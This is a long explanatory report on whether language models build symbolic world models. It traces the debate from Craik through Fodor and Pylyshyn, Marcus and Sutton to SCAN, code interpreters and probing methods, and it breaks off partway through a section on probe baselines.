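# Symbolic world models in large language systems: the case for them, the evidence that frontier models build them, and how to test their robustness

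## What is a world model, and what makes one symbolic?

A world model is a representation of an environment's state and of how actions change it, which a person, animal or machine can use to predict and plan. A chess program that stores the position of every piece and the rules for moving them has a world model. So does a driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road, knowing that a child may follow it. Researchers disagree about whether the neural networks behind chatbots have world models, and some have long argued that these networks need explicit symbols, like those of logic or computer code, to have good world models. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a leading language model had written compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games while playing them, which is a new kind of evidence for that argument.

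A large language model is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit's activation is a number that depends on the weighted sum of the activations feeding into it. Training sets the weights, and the model computes new activations for each input. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its basic training task is to predict the next token in a sequence, over trillions of tokens (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*). Further training gets the model to follow instructions and to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Many current systems also have tools. The model writes a command or program, and other software runs it and returns the result as text.

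### From Craik's tide machine to a transition rule

The idea of a world model predates artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik split reasoning into three steps: translating an external process into words, numbers or other symbols; deriving further symbols from them; and translating the result back into events. Machines could already do this. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers, predicts the height of the water by adding up oscillations of different frequencies, much as the tide does. It looks nothing like the sea, but the two share what Craik called a "relation-structure". He suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives there and act on the best, just as an engineer can test bridge designs without building each one and sending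 a train over it. Craik also warned that any model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models.

By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models, arguing that "the world is its own best model" (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). His argument is fair for a robot that can look again, but weaker where a wrong move does serious harm or can't be undone.

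In modern notation, let *s* be the state (the facts that matter at one moment), *a* an action and *T* the transition rule. Then

*s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*)

gives the next state. One application of *T* is a prediction. Planning applies *T* again and again, to its own results, until some sequence of actions reaches the goal, and only then does the agent move. The fuller definition in *From Tokens to States* (2026) adds a distribution over starting states and lets *T* return probabilities, for worlds in which the same action can turn out differently.

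The same paper points out that every language model trivially fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the text. This is correct, but that rule contains nothing about chessboards or doors. Fitting the definition therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is over whether the system also has a model of what the text is about.

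Researchers also disagree about how much a world model must contain. The term still "lacks a precise definition", according to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025). In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that uses models of the solar system. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. Next, a map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, with its moving parts, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only something like the map, a representation of the present state, and leave actions for later work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and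 widespread failure to induce robust models*, requires internal representations that are persistent, stable and updatable. Two people can therefore accept the same experimental result and still disagree about whether it shows a world model. The definition at the head of this section is relatively demanding because it requires both a state and a transition rule.

Researchers also call some systems that generate video "world models". There are hybrids too, such as *Code World Model* (2026), where code determines what happens and a video model renders it. This report is about language systems.

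### A corridor, a key and a door

A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3. A key lies in cell 1, and a locked door closes the far end of cell 3. An agent starts in cell 2 with empty hands, and its goal is to open the door. It has four actions: left, right, take and open.

Three facts fix the state: the agent's position (three values), whether it holds the key (two) and whether the door is open (two). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Three of the twelve can never come about in play, namely those with the door open and no key in hand, because the agent cannot open the door without the key and has no way to put the key down. Four actions in each of 12 states give *T* 48 entries, and one could simply list them all. A few rules do the same work. Here they are as logical rules, each with a precondition and an effect:

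- **right**: if the agent is in cell *x* and *x* < 3, it is next in cell *x* + 1.
- **left**: if the agent is in cell *x* and *x* > 1, it is next in cell *x* − 1.
- **take**: if the agent is in cell 1, it next holds the key.
- **open**: if the agent is in cell 3 and holds the key, the door is next open.

An action whose precondition fails changes nothing. Planning languages, which describe problems to automatic planners, have this general form. The same rules make a short Python function:

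```python
def T(s, a):
    x, held, opened = s
    if a == "right" and x < 3:
        x = x + 1
    elif a == "left" and x > 1:
        x = x - 1
    elif a == "take" and x == 1:
        held = True
    elif a == "open" and x == 3 and held:
        opened = True
    return (x, held, opened)
```

Calling the function with left, take, right, right and open, in that order, changes the starting state `(2, False, False)` to `(3, True, True)`. A search program can use the function to find this five-action plan before the agent acts.

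A world model inside a neural network takes a quite different form. Suppose a language model has just read a story in which somebody picks up the key and walks to the door. Its activations are vectors, lists of perhaps several thousand numbers, and no single number has to represent the position or the key. Researchers therefore have to decode the state, usually with a probe, a small classifier that might, for instance, take a weighted sum of the numbers and return "key held" when the sum passes a threshold. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained probes for similar facts, such as whether a chest in a story contains a key. The transition rule is harder to find than the state. If the network has one, it is in the weights, spread through the computation that produces new activations from earlier text.

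### What "symbolic" adds

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a symbolic system as one in which discrete units combine in structured ways. In the corridor, the parts are discrete. The position is 1, 2 or 3 and never 2.4, and changing one fact leaves the others unchanged. The rules also hold for every value of a given kind. The rule for moving right uses *x* in place of a particular cell, so a corridor of 100 cells, with 400 states and 1,600 entries in *T*, needs the same four rules with one number changed. Finally, the state persists until an action changes it, and anyone can read and correct it. Marcus emphasizes this last property most, and gives databases and the board inside a chess program as examples.

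Rules with an *x* in them depend on variable binding, the attachment of a particular value to a role. Binding is easy in code and awkward in vectors. Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and the key in cell 1. A network that merely added up one vector for each thing present would get the same total if the two changed places, just as addition gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same encoding. McCoy and colleagues work with a remedy that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990: pair each value, or filler, with its role before adding. In the simplest case the result is a list with one slot per role, so that [3, 1] means "agent in 3, key in 1" and [1, 3] means the reverse. In general the encoding is

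*W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

where *fᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the vectors for a filler and its role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* stretch, rotate and shift the outcome. A person who looked at the numbers would see no slots, yet the structure would still be there for a later part of the network to use.

The properties that make a model symbolic come in degrees, and a system can have some without the rest, so the line between symbolic and neural is not sharp. A table of all 48 transitions is discrete but has no variables. The Python function above is only partly general, because *x* is a variable but the key's cell and the corridor's length are fixed at 1 and 3. On the neural side, McCoy and colleagues approximated the activations of GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model, with the formula just given, and then edited the activations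 as if they were symbols. The model's behaviour changed as the formula predicted about 90% of the time. They conclude that the network is approximately symbolic, since a true symbol system would have followed every edit. They also discuss how a network can have representations with composed parts and still generalise poorly. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object.

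A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and operations on them. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe a family of frameworks under this name. In one, a language model translates a puzzle into logical formulas and a separate solver solves them. They leave open whether a language model with a Python interpreter counts in the same way as one with a logic solver. Both count under the broad definition above, but so does nearly every current coding agent, which makes the label somewhat less interesting.

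### Activations, notes and programs

A language system can hold a world model in three forms. A latent world model is encoded in the model's activations, which nobody can read directly. A written world model is text that the language model writes in its notes or visible reasoning, for example "cell 3, key in hand, door shut; next, open". An executable world model is a program, or a description in a planning language, that another program can run.

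The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) has a written model. Its language model receives the current state, a candidate action and the rules worked out so far, then describes the next state and expected reward in ordinary prose. GPT-6 Astra's notes are much terser. One line reproduced by ARC Prize records the turn number, the player's coordinates, its empty hands and the direction it faces in a few characters. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent build an executable Python model of each game it played. The agent could run the program, check it against every recorded observation and plan with it. Rodionov also prompted the agent to keep replacing special cases with shared rules, because a program that only lists what has happened so far is a look-up table.

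Where the world model is located affects how errors behave. When a language model writes out each next state itself, the network still computes *T*, and the text records only the results. Mistakes then accumulate. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 steps in a chain will be right only 36% of the time. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that accuracy falls substantially as the chain of predictions grows longer. A program applies the same rules at every step, so correct rules work as well at the fiftieth step as at the first. A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer each time, which makes it easier to find. One system may have a world model in all three places, and those models may disagree.

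### Present, used, correct, robust

People arguing about world models tend to conflate four questions: whether a system has a world model, whether it uses that model, whether the model is correct, and whether the model is robust.

It is easy to check whether notes or a program contain a world model, since one can open the file, but checking a network's activations takes more care. Li and colleagues require that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover the state from the activations. They also require that no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input, because then the network would have learned nothing, and that the state does not follow trivially from the output the network was trained to give. Good performance is not enough, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a stored list of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that such a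 program has a model of the game.

A network may also hold the state in one part of its activations and compute its answer from another. Researchers can test whether the network uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Li and colleagues cite a network, trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased. When the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The same test works on an agent's notes. If someone changes "key in hand" to "no key", an agent that relies on the notes should walk back to cell 1. If it opens the door anyway, it was not relying on them.

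A world model is correct to the extent that its learned rule approximates the true one, which is how the benchmark *WorldPrediction* (2025) defines a world model's performance. Counting correct predictions can be misleading. Without the words `and held`, the Python function still gives the right next state for 47 of the 48 state-action pairs, and is wrong only about trying to open the locked door from cell 3 without the key. But that error makes "right, open" the shortest plan from the start according to the function, and the plan fails. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists a failure of this general kind among the most common in two earlier models, under the name "True Local Effect, False World Model".

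Robustness is the degree to which performance survives a stated set of changes to the task. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. In the corridor, one might move the key to cell 2, add two more cells, or call the key a badge. The Python function was correct for the original corridor but gives wrong predictions after either of the first two changes. An agent that notices the failed prediction and edits one number loses little, while one that trusts the old function will try to pick up the key in cell 1 after it has been moved. Robustness therefore depends on both the system's initial model and how the system repairs it.

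## Why do some researchers hold that neural networks need explicit symbols?

People who say neural networks need symbols may mean any of three things. The representation claim is that robust intelligence needs symbolic representations somewhere, whether a system learns them or a designer builds them in. The architecture claim is that designers must build symbolic machinery into the system, because training alone will not produce it. The tool claim is that a neural network works best with external symbolic tools, such as interpreters, planners and proof checkers. This report introduces these labels. Most of the writers discussed below do not distinguish between the three claims, which causes much of the disagreement.

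The architecture claim is the strongest, since it assumes that networks need symbols and adds that training cannot provide them. A network that learned to use variables through training would fit the representation claim but refute the architecture claim. The tool claim is separate from both, because working better with a symbolic tool doesn't show that a network lacks something internally, just as working better with a spreadsheet doesn't show that an accountant's brain does.

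In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Members could have answered this way because of any of the three claims.

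### Thoughts made of parts

The oldest of the arguments is about human minds. Its targets were the connectionists, who explain thought by networks of simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, asked their readers to imagine somebody who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. He might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. Their abilities come in families, a property that Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity, and they held that thought has it as well as language. Their argument runs:

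1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. Connectionist networks have no representations of this kind, unless they implement a symbol system.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense in which a chess program is a set of transistors.

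They expected animals without language to think systematically too. An animal that didn't might learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. They were "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted, as the connectionists did, that a network can implement a symbol system, but they denied that a network could explain systematicity without doing so. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma for connectionists. A network that fails to explain systematic thought is inadequate, and one that succeeds by implementing a "language of thought" offers no alternative to it. This is the representation claim applied to people, not a claim about how engineers should build networks. A trained network that turned out to have symbols inside would be consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

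Some connectionists denied that thought is as regular as the argument from systematicity requires, as *Connectionism and the language of thought* recounts. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, the step from systematicity to symbols is an invalid inference to the best explanation. Paul Smolensky gave the most constructive reply. He meant his pairing of fillers with roles, described above, to work without a classical symbol system.

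Let John be the vector (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1). Let the role of lover be *r*₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved be *r*₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Multiply each person by his or her role and add the results. "John loves Mary" becomes the four numbers (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6), and "Mary loves John" becomes (0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8). None of the four numbers stands for John. But write the first sentence as a table with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), multiply each row by *r*₁ entry by entry, and add up:

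0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The result, (1, 0), is John. The same operation on the other sentence gives Mary. A later part of a network can therefore use this operation to identify the lover correctly for any pair of people.

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's vector code was not enough, for two reasons. The word "John" is physically present in a written sentence and can have effects, whereas the parts of Smolensky's vector are only recoverable from it. Networks also don't have to use such a code, so showing that a network *can* be systematic does not explain why every human mind *is*. The second objection is the better one, and it raises the question of what networks learn. Smolensky had observed in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that training examples never specify what the hidden units, those between input and output,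 should compute. Whether these units learn to compute something like his vector code depends on the training, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Fifteen even numbers

Marcus made the argument about learning. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) gives fifteen training examples, the even numbers from 2 to 30 written in five binary digits. The correct output is always the same as the input, so 00010 gives 00010. In informal testing, adults who were then given the input 11111 consistently answered 11111.

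Logic does not force that answer. "Copy the first four digits and write 0" fits all fifteen examples just as well. It is, however, an answer that almost nobody gives and that a simple network does give. Suppose that the network has five input units and five output units, and that each output is

*yⱼ* = σ(*bⱼ* + Σ *wⱼᵢxᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is an input digit, *wⱼᵢ* the weight from input *i* to output *j*, *bⱼ* a constant that training also adjusts, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After each example, a common learning rule changes each weight by

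Δ*wⱼᵢ* = η(*tⱼ* − *yⱼ*)*xᵢ*

where *tⱼ* is the correct output and η is a small step size. The last digit of every training input is 0, so *x*₅ is always 0 and the weights from that unit never move. The last digit of every correct output is also 0, so each example pushes *y*₅ towards 0, whatever the other inputs are. Given 11111, the network copies the first four digits and leaves the last one off: 11110. Hidden units do not rescue it, because the last output unit still has its own incoming weights, and those have learned only to keep it off.

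Marcus generalised from this case. Define the training space as all the inputs that one can make from feature values present in the training examples. The number 11111 lies outside it, because no example had a 1 in the last place. His argument is then:

1. People extend relations such as "the same as" to items outside their training space.
2. The standard networks of the 1990s, trained by error correction, cannot learn to do so.
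3. A system with variables does so automatically, because a copy operation works on whatever the variable contains.
4. So a model of human thought needs operations over variables.

To support the premise about people, Marcus cited children under 23 months old who heard a nonsense noun only as the subject of a sentence and then used it as an object, and 7-month-old infants who appeared to extend abstract patterns to new words. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he identified the functions that cause the problem as those that apply to every item of a kind and give each input a different output, such as identity and doubling. A rule that returns 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones is not in this group, because many inputs share an output.

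He claimed only that the networks cannot learn the identity function from these examples. They can represent it, since a person could set the right weights by hand. He also allowed that a different architecture might avoid the problem by implementing operations on variables. He thus made the architecture claim precise for one class of networks and supported it with a demonstration.

The failure depends on giving each digit its own input unit, output unit and weights. A network can avoid this failure by reading the digits one at a time and applying the same weights at every position, because those weights are then trained on both 0 and 1. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also apply the same weights at every position, and their attention mechanism can carry the content of one position to another, which is close to copying. They would still have trouble with a token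 that never occurred in training. The 1998 argument therefore doesn't apply to language models as it stands, and whether they bind variables has to be tested by experiments on their activations, which the next section describes.

### A queen that jumps over a knight

By 2020 the networks were much larger and Marcus's complaint had become more concrete. His paper *The Next Decade in AI* gave an example in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined. GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Marcus proposed four steps: an architecture that combines learning with symbol manipulation, a large store of knowledge, a way to reason over that knowledge, and cognitive models, which are similar to what others call world models.

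Marcus's June 2025 essay on world models used chess as its main example. A language model can recite standard openings from games in its training data, but by the middle of a game almost every position is new. To play legally from there, a player has to know where the pieces are and update that knowledge after each move. Language models of the time often failed to do this. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher forced OpenAI's reasoning model o3 into illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Yet these models had presumably been trained on the rules of chess and a vast number of games. Marcus concluded that they "never induce" a proper model of the board. He noted that an ant does better within its own small world, because it keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders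 and can walk straight home.

Marcus's evidence is good, but his conclusion goes beyond it. An illegal move shows that something went wrong between the moves so far and the move chosen. The model may have no representation of the board, or it may have one that decays, one that it does not use, or a sound one from which it works out the legal moves badly. Marcus tends to treat all of these as the absence of a world model, partly because his standard is so high. In a footnote to the essay, he doubts that a mere function from state and action to next state will be enough for general intelligence. He wants something closer to a physics engine, with lasting records of particular things, so a model might pass the test in the first section and still fail his.

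In addition, the chess results come from mid-2025 models, and a claim that something *never* emerges from training has to hold for each new model.

Scott Alexander had made that point three years earlier in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022). He observed that GPT-3, with about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, made noticeably fewer mistakes, and asked how anyone could know that the improvement would stop short of human level. He also suggested that people have world models in the same way they have utility functions, as messy habits of thought that approximate the mathematical ideal when all goes well. He put Marcus's questions for GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to the model's 63%. He argued that her brain had all the parts of an adult's and ran the same processes, only worse. On his view, the brain starts by predicting patterns and builds up layers of abstraction,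 some of which end up looking like formal logic.

Alexander's example is a single child, but his argument doesn't depend on a large sample. If people's world models are approximate and grow out of pattern recognition, then approximate behaviour in a network does not prove that the network can't form one. Alexander disputed the claim that symbols must be built into the architecture, but he had no objection to something like symbols emerging. He said he was close to 50-50 on whether his account of the brain was true. He gave a 66% chance that the first system most people accept as artificial general intelligence would descend from the deep learning of the time, without a deliberate addition of the symbolic kind that Marcus wanted.

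Marcus responded to the comparison with people in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (2025), published by Communications of the ACM. He wrote that he was not interested in a general intelligence that cannot do arithmetic, and that the prize would be to combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the power of digital computers. This is a reasonable argument for giving a mind good instruments, which is the tool claim, but it sidesteps the comparison.

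### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the most influential argument against building in symbols. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) recounts how researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly put their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then general methods that exploit more computation, above all search and learning, overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that designers should build systems that can make discoveries, without building in what people have already discovered. In 2025 he told *Nature* (in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*) that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

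History mostly supports Sutton's case against hand-made knowledge. The Cyc project began writing down common sense as logical rules in 1984 and now has more than 25 million of them, but it has not produced a machine with common sense. Symbols don't have to be hand-made, though, and Sutton's own example of chess makes it harder to use his essay against symbols in general. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search over an explicit board with explicit rules. Stockfish, the best chess program of 2025, still combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. The clearest case for Sutton is DeepMind's MuZero (2020), which learned its own transition rule and played chess as well as a predecessor that had been given the rules, though it also searched a tree of moves.

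Built-in structure can also reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, combined a neural network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about their relations. By her account, a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task. Her system needs a tenth as many to reach the same accuracy, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. Sutton would probably say that such advantages disappear as computation gets cheaper, but for now they are useful when data are scarce.

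### Checking a plan before acting on it

A separate argument, based on safety, would still apply even if purely neural systems became very capable. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Testing shows how a system behaved only in the cases tried. For a system that might run a power grid, they wanted an assurance that also covers untried cases. They proposed three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. Such a proof has to be about something explicit, so the system or the people overseeing it need an explicit world model.

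In the corridor from the first section, suppose the specification is that the agent never tries the door without the key. A verifier can run any proposed plan through the Python function and check each state along the way. It rejects "right, open" before the agent moves. It can also certify a general policy by checking all 12 states, whereas watching the agent could never certify one.

Belle and Marcus (2026) point out that a network computes a probability distribution over outcomes, some of which may violate a constraint that must hold. They also concede that training a network to satisfy a constraint does not guarantee that its later outputs will satisfy it. This is a reason to prefer a separate check when the network acts over symbolic knowledge mixed into its training.

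The weak point is the world model, because a proof is only as good as the model it relies on. Given the faulty version of the corridor function, without `and held`, the verifier would certify the plan that fails. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that for most of the physical world nobody has models good enough to support strong guarantees. The proposal has nonetheless had successors. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories to explain its data and attach probabilities to its answers, so that it could represent doubt about whether its world model is right as well as about what the model predicts.

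The argument does not require humans to write the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to help. It therefore does not support the architecture claim. It supports a version of the tool claim in which the tool serves accountability rather than performance, and it would apply even to a system that did not need symbols to think.

### From SCAN to meta-learning

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni contributed a series of experiments to the dispute over systematicity, first finding a failure and then a way around it. They published the first set in 2018 as *Generalization without Systematicity*. For these experiments they built SCAN, a small artificial language whose 20,910 commands translate into sequences of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk around left" becomes a left turn and a step, repeated four times. A person who learns a new verb,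 "dax", would know at once what "dax twice" means. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the standard for translation a few years earlier, to test whether they could do the same.

When networks trained on a random 80% of the commands and were tested on the rest, the best one got 99.8% right. Other experiments held out particular kinds of commands. In one, the networks trained on commands that need at most 22 actions and were tested on longer ones, which need up to 48. The best result was about 21%. In another, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while the other verbs appeared in every kind of combination. The best network then got about 1% right on combinations such as "jump twice" and "jump around left". When combinations with "turn left" were held out instead, accuracy was about 90%, probably because the action for turning left occurs in the translations of many other commands.

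These results seemed to fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book comparison, and for several years people cited them in support of the architecture claim. Then Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training but used a standard transformer with no symbolic parts. Instead of a single language, they trained it on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In every puzzle, the network saw a few example phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases. Word meanings changed from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising them didn't help. The network had to learn how to pick up a word from an example and use it in a new combination.

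Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people on an invented language in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repeating. After 14 examples, people interpreted new phrases correctly 81% of the time and the network 82%, and the network made some of the errors typical of people. After similar training on SCAN, it made errors on fewer than 1% of the commands in the "jump" test but got every command wrong in the test with longer sequences.

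This is strong evidence against the architecture claim, at least for the kind of generalisation in the "jump" test. Nobody built variables into the network, yet it learned to treat a new word as a value that can fill a role. A defender of the claim can reply that the symbols came from the training data, since an explicit grammar designed by people generated every puzzle. That is true, and it shifts the dispute from what networks can learn to what their training has to contain. The failure on long sequences also gives the defender some support, because a rule for "twice" should work however long the answer is.

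This success does not count against the representation claim, because the network may have formed something like variables in its activations, and a behavioural score cannot show whether it did. The tool claim is supported by the fact that a short program applying SCAN's rules gets everything right, whatever the length. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues used 14 examples to prompt a large pretrained language model to break each command into simpler ones, and it solved at least 99% of SCAN, including long sequences. The model wrote its answers in a compact Python notation and a script expanded them, so ordinary software handled part of the earlier difficulty with length.

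### Who was right about code interpreters?

From 2025 the argument turned to commercial products. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that the leading companies had adopted his position without admitting it. OpenAI's o3 could write Python programs and run them in an interpreter, which is a purely symbolic machine. With it, o3 filled crossword grids correctly, while a version of ChatGPT without it, as far as he could tell, produced words such as "RCRCT". When Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 4 model, it showed that tools raised the model's score on a hard examination well above what further training achieved. Marcus also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who considered it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

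Marcus went further in 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he singled out one file of 3,167 lines, much of it a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He credited the agent's quality to such code rather than to scaling. In a May post, which traeai copied, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He told the World Science Festival that what people call the harness, the software around a model, "is really symbolic AI".

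Critics were quick to object to Marcus's essay. In a Hacker News discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter called ACCount36 wrote that it "looks like a surrender to me", arguing that if giving a language model Python counts as a win for Marcus, then the AI companies have been winning since 2022. Others accused him of retreating from a bold claim to one that hardly anyone disputes. A defender answered that the essay's point was that leaders of the field had dismissed the need for symbols for years. The blog *Genuine Intelligence* disagreed with Marcus's reading of the leaked code. It argued that Claude Code often sends the language model a request in plain English where a programmer would expect deterministic code, and that this makes Claude Code less reliable.

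The charge that Marcus changed his view is only partly fair, because he has called for hybrids all along. In 2018 he described deep learning as one tool among many, a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers. Geoffrey Hinton, on the other side of the debate, told an audience that same year that recent progress had come from data and not from "people putting programs inside". Anyone who took Hinton's view as a reason to reject every use of symbolic software has turned out to be wrong.

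But Marcus's evidence is for the tool claim. His best evidence is that Grok 4 did better with tools than without, although those tools included web search as well as Python, and looking something up is not reasoning with variables. He gives no such comparison for Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of its quality comes from the if-then rules and how much from the model. Many lines of conditional code also don't amount to a world model. A web browser has far more of them, and running a chatbot in one doesn't give the chatbot a model of chess.

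People wrote the code interpreter, but the language model writes the program it runs, including whatever variables and rules the problem requires. This also makes it difficult to count the interpreter as "literally" putting programs inside, as Marcus does. If the program is good, the network has used its training to produce a symbolic representation of the problem, which supports the representation claim but weakens the architecture claim. Marcus partly acknowledges this when he complains that the code still comes from a system that depends on similarity to its training examples, and so goes wrong on unfamiliar problems. Whether the code does fail on such problems is a better test of his position than the number of tools in a harness.

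Marcus's critics mostly reject the architecture claim but readily accept the tool claim. The software engineer Brooker (2025) wrote that language models joined to interpreters, databases and solvers can do things that the models alone never will, and can do others far more cheaply. Brooker has no interest in vindicating neurosymbolic AI, yet this is as strong a version of the tool claim as any Marcus has made, which shows how little the "neurosymbolic" label matters.

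Researchers still disagree about whether tools are enough. Marcus calls neurosymbolic AI "necessary but not sufficient", and says that adding an interpreter to a model provides much less integration than the problem needs. In April 2026 he praised a hybrid system that solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with nearly a hundred times less energy than the neural system it was compared with. But he added, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, that the system was designed for that purpose, and that he would like a general system that could induce whatever a particular situation requires. Five months later he was writing about GPT-6 Astra, which had begun to do something similar in games that were new to it.

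## Do language models form world models in their activations?

Language models form at least parts of world models in their activations. Researchers have decoded game boards, the beliefs of characters in stories, and the links between names and facts, and have changed models' answers by editing those representations. The evidence is strongest for small networks that learn a single game, and it is better for states than for transition rules. It is directly relevant to the dispute over symbols because nobody designed these representations.

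### Reading a fact out and writing one in

Nearly all the evidence comes from two methods, probing and intervention. To probe a language model for whether the agent holds the key, a researcher collects several thousand short stories about the corridor, runs the model on each, and records the vector of activations **h** in one layer at the last word. The researcher labels each vector 1 if the agent now holds the key and 0 if it doesn't, then fits a linear probe, the weighted sum with a threshold described earlier, to these labels and checks it on stories not used in the fitting. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of hidden units, which makes it a small neural network.

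A probe's high accuracy shows that the fact can be recovered from the activations, but not that the language model worked it out. Activations preserve much of the text, and the text determines whether the agent has the key, so a strong probe with enough examples can learn to infer this itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that succeeds has memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

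A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a difference, or selectivity, of 4.5 points. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the random task shows that the nonlinear probe can learn much more by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected to this one. They argued that the control task rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles the real one, because a word's random tag never changes, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.

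A newer yardstick asks how much the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe's score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

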